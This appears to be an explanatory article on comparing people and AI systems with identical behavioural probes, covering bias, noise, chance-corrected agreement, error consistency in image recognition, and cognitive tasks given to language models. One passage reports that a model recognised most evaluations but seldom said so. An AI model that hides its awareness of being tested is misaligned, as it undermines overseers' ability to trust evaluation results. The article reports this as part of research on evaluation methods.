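# Testing people and AI systems with the same behavioural probes

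## What it means to give people and machines the same test

A behavioural probe is a controlled input that a researcher gives to a decision-maker to see how the output changes. The decision-maker may be a person, such as a judge, recruiter or examiner, or an AI model. Social scientists have used such probes on people since at least the 1970s. Large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce their own) now also mark essays and screen job applications, so researchers give them many of the same probes and compare their answers with people's.

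The method suits any decision-maker whose workings are hidden. An engineer can read every number inside a neural network and still not know why it turned down an applicant. People are no easier to understand, and asking them for their reasons is of limited help. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) drew on his audits of hiring managers and a medical algorithm, and observed that people form explanations of their behaviour after the fact and change them. So the researcher sets the explanations aside, varies the input, records the output and looks for a rule that would produce the pattern.

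Policy-capturing is an established version of this in psychology. *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes how participants judge a series of invented cases whose features vary, and a regression then estimates how much weight each feature carried. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a protocol for a study of doctors, cautions that the fitted model can predict a doctor's judgments accurately without showing what the doctor was thinking. The method also can't measure the effect of a feature the researcher held fixed, such as age if every invented patient is fifty years old.

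How people behave under such tests matters for AI because people supply much of the standard that AI has to meet, and their labels often serve as the correct answers. Buckner (2021) points out in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that ImageNet, a database for training image-recognition systems, holds 14 million pictures that people annotated by hand. If the annotators shared a mistaken habit, a network that learned it would score better as a result. Buckner also argues that critics tend to overestimate human competence when they compare machines with people, and that human decision-making is opaque too.

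AI systems are also judged against people's scores. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test that AI systems also take, and claims of "superhuman" AI depend on it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 such baselines and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure the difference between human and AI performance. Some baselines are very small. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, mention a claim, based on one human annotator, that an image classifier had beaten humans.

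Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes. The protection this oversight gives depends on how often the reviewer is wrong, and on whether the reviewer and the system get the same cases wrong.

### Three designs

A matched pair consists of two inputs that differ in one feature. The difference between responses to the two inputs is called a condition effect. In the hiring audit, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with invented résumés under different names, and White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Changing only one feature is hard. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter on measuring unfairness, notes that a name is only a signal of race, and that employers may also have read it as a sign of social class or preferred familiar names.

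A factorial experiment varies two or more features at once and tests every combination. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges, which varied how sympathetic the defendant in a simulated appeal seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Unlike two separate matched pairs, this design lets the researcher see whether one feature changes the effect of the other. For example, in *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about pictures, showing each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant liked, and asking the question either before or after the picture. The figures are the percentages of correct answers from 100 online participants, who chose between two options each time.

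| Picture shown for | Question after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| As long as the participant liked | 75.8 | 81.0 |

Knowing the question in advance added 5.2 points for people who had time to look, and only 1.8 for people who did not.

A repeated test presents the same item again, either to the same decision-maker or to others who do the same job. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners after about seven months, giving each 25 pairs of prints that they had compared before. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite conclusion.

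In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 49 participants saw each question again if they had got it wrong, which helps to separate a guess from a settled mistake. This check does not catch lucky guesses, because questions that people got right were not repeated.

Researchers can also combine repetition with small variations. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 families of four nearly identical easy questions and ran AI models on each question several times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of getting all four versions right four times each averaged 85.8%. Four people solved the original question in each family, but nobody answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

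### Accuracy, bias, noise and shared errors

Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is how often or how closely the answers match the correct ones. It gives little information about the kind of mistake. Bias is systematic error in one direction, which remains after averaging many judgments. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same thing, whether by different judges or by one judge at different times.

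Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for his work on biases, set out the relation between the two in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The left-hand side is the average of the squared errors. On the right, bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The equation holds because each error equals the average error plus a deviation from it. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero over all the errors because the deviations add up to zero.

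Suppose that an essay deserves 60 marks, and that two graders each read it four times without remembering the earlier readings.

| | Marks given | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 64, 64, 64, 64 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 64 |
| Grader B | 56, 64, 64, 56 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 60 |

The two graders have the same total error, but averaging helps only grader B, whose high and low marks cancel. Marks won't usually cancel this neatly. In general, the average of *n* independent readings has an expected squared error of bias² + noise²/*n*, so four readings would cut B's figure from 16 to 4 and leave A's at 16. The formula holds only if the readings are independent. If a whole panel of graders gives extra marks for long essays, adding more graders like them will not remove the error.

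Researchers often average human ratings for this reason. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) used human scores as the reference for evaluating an LLM judge, a language model that scores pieces of text. The reliability of a single human rater was modest, between 0.492 and 0.545 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average of three raters was reliable enough to use.

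The same remedy can be useless for a model. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) reports a model that inferred fans' ratings of an experience from their written comments. Its repeated runs correlated at 0.992 and matched exactly 87% of the time, so where its ratings differed from the fans' own, averaging more runs would not have closed the gap. The paper also takes this consistency as evidence that the model measures something real and reproducible. The consistency does show that the scores are reproducible, but not that they measure something real, because a program that scored every comment by its length would also be perfectly consistent.

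Models are not always this steady. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable LLM judge on one benchmark, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Noise depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to measure it each time.

Measuring noise does not require knowing the right answer. In what Kahneman calls a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case to several employees who do interchangeable work and looks at the spread of their answers. At one insurance company, executives expected the underwriters to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%. A matched pair can likewise reveal a bias even when nobody knows the right answer, as long as everyone agrees that the altered feature should make no difference.

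Two decision-makers with the same accuracy may get quite different items wrong. This matters for oversight, because a reviewer who is right 80% of the time can catch many of a model's mistakes if the two get different items wrong, but hardly any if they get the same ones wrong. Researchers use the term "error consistency" for how far two decision-makers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

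Kang and colleagues measured something close to this on their 960 picture questions. SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, disagreed with the majority of people who glimpsed the picture on about 370 questions. If its errors had been random at its level of accuracy, it would have disagreed on about 430. A similar condition effect also does not guarantee similar errors. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found language models that reproduced the direction of a human effect but made different mistakes.

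### Agreement beyond chance

When there is no answer key, researchers often measure agreement instead. But raw agreement can be high by chance when people give one answer most of the time. If two examiners each passed 90% of candidates at random, they would, on average, both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Agreement of 91% would therefore be only nine percentage points above chance.

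Chance-corrected agreement asks how much of the available room above chance the two have covered:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the two examiners, this gives (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Cohen's kappa applies the formula to two raters who sort items into categories, and calculates expected agreement from how often each rater uses each category. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses, which suits marks. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, missing ratings and several kinds of scale. It is usually written as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which is the same formula rearranged, but it calculates expected disagreement from all raters' pooled ratings. Researchers commonly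 treat an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

A difference between people and models on a single coefficient can come mostly from a few test items. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with three language models on 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. The models' alpha, a measure of consistency, was about twice the examiners', but most of the difference came from three answers on a point where the marking regulations gave no guidance. On the other twelve, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners.

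*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* compares its model's repeatability with the kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 that are typical of human coders on subjective tasks. Those kappas measure agreement between different people, while the model's repeatability measures agreement between its own repeated scores. A closer human comparison would be one coder doing the same work twice.

Even agreement between different models doesn't show they are right. In *Stable Personas* (2026), three language models from different companies rated simulated people for signs of ADHD, and their ratings agreed closely (0.90 on the intraclass correlation, a related measure for numerical scores). The paper cautions that this agreement may come from shared biases.

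### How an identical test can differ

A test can differ between people and machines even when the items are the same. The materials, the working conditions, the incentives, the participants' knowledge of being tested, and the choice of which people or systems to sample can all differ.

People and machines can receive different input from the same file. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone points out that human vision is sharp only at the centre of the gaze, while a network may receive a whole photograph at uniform resolution. Kang and colleagues encountered a similar problem with V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures. People scored only 60.6% under the easiest viewing condition, compared with a published human score of 98.95% on the full set of questions and in a different format. Kang and colleagues suspect that some of the details were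 too small to make out on a screen of fixed size.

Written tasks have a similar problem, because someone has to turn the experiment into a prompt. For *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote one specification for each of 258 psychology experiments and generated both the human task and the model's prompt from it. This solves the wording problem, but a model that saw the test items in training may still be remembering the answers, as OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains.

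Working conditions include time, tools and fatigue. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, 13 of 20 models outscored people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Yet the same researchers reviewed 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this type and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit.

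Kelly and colleagues let their human solvers use pen and paper but no calculator or web search, to match models that had no tools. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build AI agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, then compared their work with that of an agent running on the same model. This is a reasonable picture of how people now work, but the "human" score is the score of a person together with the system under test. Fatigue affects only the human participants. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to limit how much they ask people to remember, and to avoid tiring them unless fatigue is part of the question.

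Incentives are harder to match. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, the human participants had up to five hours per challenge, some with their screens recorded to confirm that they weren't using AI, and were paid on completion. A model isn't paid, and its nearest equivalent to pay is whatever its training rewarded and whatever the prompt asks for. The stakes can be artificial for people too. *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care* notes that written cases cannot reproduce the stress of the real decision, though they give every participant the same information.

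Participants in field experiments don't know they are being tested, unlike those in most other experiments. The employers in the résumé study thought the applicants were real, whereas a doctor who reads invented cases for a researcher knows the patients are not. Models may also notice that they are being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, British government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, so a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it thought the situation was real.

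Finally, the human baseline depends on who took the test. Cowley and colleagues want researchers to choose deliberately between novices and experts, and to exclude members of the research team. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing experiments, recruited 24 experienced researchers, paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best of two or more human attempts at each task as its baseline. That is much harder to match than the average score of participants who were not selected for expertise or given time to prepare.

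The choice of items can bias the result just as much. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of their four human solvers had answered correctly, and individual solvers' accuracy rose from 80.3% on the candidate questions to 90.8% on the final set. At least one AI model had also answered each question wrongly while the team was writing the exam. This selection suited their aim of finding easy things that models get wrong, but it makes the exam a poor choice for a neutral comparison of people and machines.

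It is less clear what a sample of a model's answers represents. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) attributes a model's answers to its training, the prompt instructions, the method of generating the text and any persona the researcher supplies. It also notes that models often under-represent some social groups even with a persona. Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers from one model vary very little, so ten runs of a model are not much like ten people.

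According to OECS, some researchers hold that people and models should face identical tests despite these differences, while others would adapt the test to each. The case for adapting it starts from auxiliary demands, the things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure, such as remembering the instructions or using an unfamiliar answer format. Firestone argues that a low score may reflect such constraints on performance rather than a lack of competence. But a researcher who changes the test for one side has to show that the change did not also make the task itself easier. Researchers can report whichever approach they take. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between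 their test and the model's.

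## Image recognition: do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

A person and an image-recognition network can get the same score on a set of pictures and still recognise objects in different ways. One might go by an object's outline and the other by its surface pattern. Their scores would not show this difference, but their mistakes might, since a misleading surface pattern would fool only the one that relies on it.

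In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compared the errors of people and networks. They reasoned that two decision-makers with the same strategy should fail on the same pictures, so unrelated errors are evidence of different strategies. Shared errors are weaker evidence of a common strategy, because different methods can lead to the same answers, as when two computer programs sort a list in different ways.

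### How to count shared errors

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose that two decision-makers have accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the pictures and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Adding these gives the agreement to expect by chance:

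expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a person names 90 of 100 pictures correctly and a network names 80, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 of the 100 pictures, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23.

| Out of 100 pictures | If errors were unrelated | In this example |
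|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 75 |
| Only the person right | 18 | 15 |
| Only the network right | 8 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 5 |

With a kappa of 0.23, the person and the network here fail together two and a half times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. A person checking this network's work would know the right answer for 15 of its 20 mistakes, compared with 18 if the errors were unrelated.

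Unequal accuracy limits kappa. The person in the example got ten more pictures right than the network, so they must differ on at least ten, which caps their agreement at 0.90 and their kappa at 0.62. In general, the highest possible agreement is 1 − |p₁ − p₂|.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning for two decision-makers of equal accuracy. If one copies the other's result on some of the pictures and responds independently on the rest, kappa is the share of results copied.

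### The 2020 experiment

Geirhos and colleagues reused data from earlier laboratory experiments, in which participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Ten participants saw each of 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The correct answer for a cue-conflict picture was the shape. Only two people saw the fourth set, which consisted of ordinary photographs.

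The researchers compared these people with 16 standard convolutional networks, which look for patterns by passing small filters over a picture. All had learned from ImageNet. They also tested CORnet-S, a network that its designers had modelled on the visual system of primates and that led a ranking of "brain-like" networks. These are the main kappa values for the cue-conflict pictures:

| Pair | Kappa |
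|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50, a standard network | 0.711 |
| AlexNet, a network from 2012, and people | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |

On all three kinds of altered picture, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. The highest consistency between any two networks was 0.793, even though one had 121 layers and the other 18. Networks that did better on ImageNet were more consistent with people on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict pictures or line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

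The conclusion is plausible, but the kappas are weaker evidence for it than they appear. On the cue-conflict pictures, people averaged 77.5% correct and ResNet-50 scored 18%. With accuracies that far apart, kappa can't exceed about 0.12, so the observed 0.068 was more than half of the maximum. On the line drawings, people scored 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, which limits kappa to about 0.05. A kappa close to zero was therefore inevitable, and it adds little to the fact that people could recognise line drawings and the network could not. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 both scored 18% on the cue-conflict pictures, so their kappa had no such limit. The silhouettes allow a fairer comparison between people and ResNet-50, because with scores of 75.4% and 54%, kappa could reach about 0.55.

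Random variation is a separate problem. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for a kappa is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in earlier work. They then reanalysed a 2021 comparison of people with 52 networks. People were still more consistent with each other than networks were with people, but many of the differences between networks were too small to be statistically reliable. The reanalysis doesn't correct for unequal accuracy. For new experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures per decision-maker and an accuracy of around 75%.

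### Newer networks and models that also read text

The networks in the 2020 experiment are now mainly of historical interest. Many of their successors learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures or more, including blurred and grainy ones, so blur and grain no longer test how a network handles unfamiliar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures. Nineteen students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

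| | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best network (a version of EVA) | 67.5 |
| Best human observer | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 |
| Average human observer | 47.0 |

Better performance did not make the networks' errors much more like people's. The kappas between networks and people ranged from about 0 to 0.45, much as they did for older networks. One distortion covered the picture with small patches from other photographs, which at the highest setting hid about 92% of the object. Some networks could still name the object, probably from traces of the background. Li and colleagues describe this as both a superhuman strategy and a possible shortcut. Only one participant saw each picture, so the experiment has no kappa between two people. Without that comparison, a value of 0.4 between a network and a person is hard to interpret.

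Work from 2026 does include that comparison, but the results differ. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tested several kinds of distortion at different strengths and found that people were more consistent with each other than almost any model was with them. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on silhouettes, and the strongest general-purpose models reached kappas of 0.54 to 0.59 with people. This was higher than the average between two people, though some individuals scored as high. For silhouettes, at least, the 2020 finding no longer holds for the best models.

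*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) confirms that a model can agree with people more than people agree with each other. This can happen because a model that errs on the pictures most people find hard will agree fairly well with each person, while two people also differ in their individual lapses and guesses.

Accuracy alone does not produce this resemblance. The picture-and-text model SigLIP was more accurate than people on the silhouettes in *More Accurate, Less Human*. Its successes correlated at 0.53 with the share of people who got each picture right, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

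Kang and colleagues found a larger gap on their picture questions, which test more than object naming. The best models agreed with the majority human answer at a kappa of about 0.4. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others at 0.63 when they knew the question in advance and could look for as long as they liked.

The kind of error a model made depended partly on how it combines picture and text. Dual encoders such as SigLIP process the two separately and then compare the results. Their errors mostly resembled those of people who had seen the picture for only 80 milliseconds, but the resemblance was no closer than their low accuracy would predict. Autoregressive models, which include most chatbots that accept pictures, process the picture together with the question. The errors of the stronger ones resembled those of people who had taken their time, and more closely than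 their accuracy would predict. This was true even of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 93.5%, compared with 81.0% for people in the easiest condition.

Kang and colleagues also asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under a given viewing condition, such as a brief glimpse. The instruction changed 9% to 60% of answers, depending on the model, but the new answers were no closer to those people had given in that condition. The models' accuracy varied by at most 3 percentage points between conditions, compared with 14 for people. Prompting a model in this way therefore can't replace testing people.

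People and models also differ on other visual tasks. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave both six tests of chart reading. Every model's pattern of errors was much less like people's than the patterns of two groups of people would be expected to be like each other, though the models included GPT-4V, which is now old. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and 1,250 people search a picture for a target. The error rates of people and models had a correlation of 0.82, so similar things made the search hard for both. But when the target was absent, people looked for longer in order to answer correctly, while in complex searches the models heavily favoured one answer, either "present" or "absent".

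Kappa has two weaknesses that matter more as models improve. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its kappa with people must approach zero, because it has hardly any errors left to share. We then can't tell from a kappa near zero whether the model sees as people do. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each side chose. If a person takes a cat for a dog and a network takes it for an elephant, the two count as agreeing. *HumanDec* (2026) examined the wrong answers themselves and found that models trained on people's choices predicted the specific wrong category a person picked more often than models trained on the correct labels did. The models trained on correct labels were generally better at predicting people's choices overall, presumably because most of those choices are correct.

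### Performance and competence

A real difference in errors can still have a superficial cause. Firestone borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows or can do, and performance, how it behaves on a particular occasion. A fluent English speaker may lose track of a long sentence because of limited memory, despite knowing the grammar.

Developmental psychologists use the distinction when they test infants. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. So psychologists measured how long infants looked at a display. The infants stared longer at an object that floated without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they did expect unsupported objects to fall. Firestone wants comparisons of people and machines to make similar allowances, and describes three ways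 to do it.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the machine some of the limits that people have. Researchers can often make a network misclassify a photograph through changes so small that people don't notice them. The network receives every detail of the file, while people see it on a screen through eyes that lose fine detail, so this doesn't by itself prove the astonishing difference between human and machine vision that critics took it to show. In an experiment that Firestone describes, researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool them. To turn "cat" into "dog", the changes now had to add visibly doglike features, and people who saw the result briefly also tended to answer "dog". Low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail from a picture, works on a similar principle, and the 2026 work on it reports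 that it makes models behave more like people.

Researchers can also put machine-like limits on people. Some networks classify patterns that look like meaningless noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the crossword pattern as grey and white bars, but the network has to pick from a fixed list of labels. In an experiment by Firestone and a colleague, people who had to choose from labels on the same list agreed with the network more often than expected by chance. Researchers can also limit viewing time. Many image-recognition networks process a picture in a single pass, which may be more like a person's first glimpse than a long look.

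Using the same materials for people and networks sometimes puts one side at a disadvantage, and it is then fairer to adapt the task to each. In one set of experiments, people could recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy dropped sharply once the piece shrank below a certain size. A network's accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, which led researchers to conclude that only people rely on indivisible visual features. However, they had selected the pieces in experiments on people. When other researchers selected pieces for the network instead, its accuracy also dropped sharply. The network still relied on different parts of the picture than people did, but the results no longer supported the claim that it used a fundamentally different process.

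Some differences between people and networks remain after these adjustments. Firestone gives the example of judging whether two simple shapes are the same. In a 2018 experiment, people learned one version of this task from six examples, while the best convolutional network was still no better than chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and nothing about the task obviously favoured people. Firestone took this as good evidence that those networks lacked the ability. The result concerns only convolutional networks and doesn't extend to current vision-language models.

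Firestone also discusses Buckner's charge that critics overestimate human competence, a habit Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". People who laugh at a machine's mistake may be comparing it with a skilled, attentive person in good conditions and forgetting how often real people fail. The choice of person can make a real difference to the comparison. On Li and colleagues' distorted pictures, GPT-4o scored about one percentage point below the best observer but seven above the average one.

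### When matched conditions hide a gap

Firestone asks whether machines see as people do, and he separates this from the engineering question of how to build a useful machine. A hospital or car maker that wants to use a network has to care about its performance. Firestone mentions a network that classified an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplough. If an unusual training set caused the error, the network might have learned better from other pictures, but a car using the network as trained would still misclassify the bus.

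The networks' preference for texture over shape is a similar case. When researchers trained networks on pictures whose texture did not indicate the object, the networks learned to use shape. So the preference came at least partly from the training pictures, and the design did not make it unavoidable. In Geirhos and colleagues' data, the network with the strongest preference for shape had a kappa of 0.195 with people on the cue-conflict pictures, about three times that of ResNet-50. Some of this increase may reflect higher accuracy, since shape gave the correct answer. The original networks still used texture, though, which would have affected anyone who relied on them.

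Testing people and networks under the same conditions can also hide an important gap between them. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used computer-generated images of 51 kinds of object, both upright and rotated to odd angles. Twenty-four people and five image-recognition networks chose between two names for each image. Their scores were the percentages of correct answers.

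| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five networks (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |

A researcher who tested people only at 40 milliseconds, to match the networks' single pass, would conclude that people and networks recognised rotated objects about equally well. With no time limit, people took two seconds on average and were more than 30 percentage points ahead. The networks could not have used the extra time, because their design fixes the amount of processing. Under Firestone's approach, this might count as a constraint on performance, but for a user it is a limit on what the network can do.

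Even when people saw each picture for only 40 milliseconds, they and the networks tended to fail on different pictures. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline. The networks' errors were more consistent with each other's than with people's.

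The choice of pictures may account for some of this gap. Ollikka and colleagues selected nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, and similar networks are likely to share its weaknesses. But on the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had got right, people were still almost always correct, while the best of the five networks scored 82%. The gap also wasn't common to all machines. Among the vision-language models, accuracy on rotated objects ranged from 45.8% for Claude 3 Opus to 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was close to the accuracy of people without a time limit.

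Researchers can avoid the problem by testing people under more than one condition. Kang and colleagues recommend that the standard human baseline come from people who read the question first and look at the picture for as long as they like, since this is closest to how researchers test vision-language models. They keep the brief viewing conditions for diagnosing errors. They also suggest letting people zoom in when a question depends on small details, so that screen size doesn't determine the result.

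Viewing time also matters for human oversight. In the experiment with rotated objects, the participants could have corrected nearly all of the five networks' mistakes with two seconds per picture, but with only 40 milliseconds they would have been wrong on about 30% of the rotated pictures themselves.

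## Psychology tasks: the same effect with different errors

Researchers who study image recognition compare which pictures people and networks get wrong. Psychologists more often measure a condition effect, such as how much harder people find one version of a task than another. Researchers now run many of these experiments on language models. Doing worse on the same version as people do is not enough on its own to show that a model works like a person.

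Two people can show the same condition effect with very different error rates, because the effect is only a difference between two numbers. Someone who makes mistakes on 5% of the easy items and 25% of the hard ones shows an effect of 20 percentage points. So does someone who makes mistakes on 40% and 60%, although this person can hardly do the task.

Hou and colleagues designed CogBattery to compare the errors that people and language models make. They tested 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 13 tasks covering memory, attention, confidence and reasoning about other people's beliefs. They rewrote each task as text and compared the models with the people in an earlier study of that task.

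### Matching letters

In the 2-back task, letters appear one after another, and the participant says whether each is the same as the letter two places earlier. Capitals don't matter. A short sequence might go like this:

| Position | Letter | Two places earlier | Correct answer | Kind of letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | – | No match | Ordinary |
| 2 | V | – | No match | Ordinary |
| 3 | g | G | Match | Target |
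| 4 | K | V | No match | Ordinary |
| 5 | k | g | No match | Lure |
| 6 | R | K | No match | Ordinary |

A lure is a letter that repeats a recent one, but at the wrong distance to count as a match. People wrongly answer "match" more often to lures than to ordinary letters, and so did the models. The models would therefore look human if we compared only the difference between these two conditions.

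But the models also answered "match" to 32.8% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7.1% for people. They barely distinguished targets from lures, answering "match" to targets only 4.8 percentage points more often than to lures, compared with 36.7 points for people. Sixteen models gave nearly the same answer every time. Without them, the models' false-alarm rate on ordinary letters was still 23.8 points above the human rate.

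Thirty-two models met the very low standard of responding "match" to targets more often than chance would explain. Nineteen of them had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on matches and non-matches) below 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

### Naming colours

In the usual Stroop test, people see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink. They are slower and make more mistakes when the two conflict, as when the word "red" appears in blue. Hou and colleagues replaced the ink with a written colour label and told the models to give the label and ignore the word. These are the percentages of correct answers:

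| | Word and colour agree | Word and colour conflict |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6 | 92.5 |
| Models | 92.6 | 55.5 |

The conflict lowered accuracy by 5.1 points for people and 37.1 points for models. On the conflicting items, models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

The effect may have different causes in people and models. People find it hard to stop themselves reading a word. A model receives both the word and the colour as text, so it might instead lose track of which one the instructions asked for. Much of the human effect also consists of slower answers, which accuracy doesn't measure, and the text version records no response times.

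### Reporting confidence

Another task consisted of two-choice questions in French, each followed by a confidence rating. People got 72.2% right with an average confidence of 79.3%. The models got 65.9% right with an average confidence of 85.9%, so they were more overconfident.

A participant can be overconfident on average and still be more confident about right answers than wrong ones. Hou and colleagues measured how well confidence separates the two with the type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same participant, with a tie counting as half.

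Suppose someone gave three right answers with confidence ratings of 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong answers with ratings of 70 and 60. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in four pairs, the lower rating in one, and the same rating in one, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Someone who always reported 90 would score 0.5, however accurate their answers were.

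People averaged 0.714 and models 0.573. A reviewer who used the average model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check would do only slightly better than one who picked them at random.

The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did. Before a model writes its answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and Hou and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options. In the 41 models where they could do this for at least half of the questions, the probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.763, slightly above the human figure, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be right, but the models' stated confidence reflected little of it.

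Betting was an even poorer measure of confidence. In an artificial grammar task, the models could bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time but always made the low bet. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and swapped which letter meant which amount, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Their bets mostly reflected a preference for a letter rather than confidence.

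### Size and resemblance to people

Some of these differences disappear in larger models. The table shows how far the models were from the human average, both for the whole group and for the nine largest models that answered without reasoning first. Each of these nine has at least 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Measure | All 54 models | Nine large models |
|---|---|---|
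| False alarms on ordinary letters, 2-back | +0.257 | +0.351 |
| Extra Stroop errors under conflict | +0.320 | +0.043 |
| Responses when the rule was to withhold one | +0.040 | −0.214 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | −0.141 | −0.026 |

The large models were close to people on the Stroop test and on confidence, but not on 2-back. With only nine models, all of these figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the 2-back difference runs from 0.095 to 0.644.

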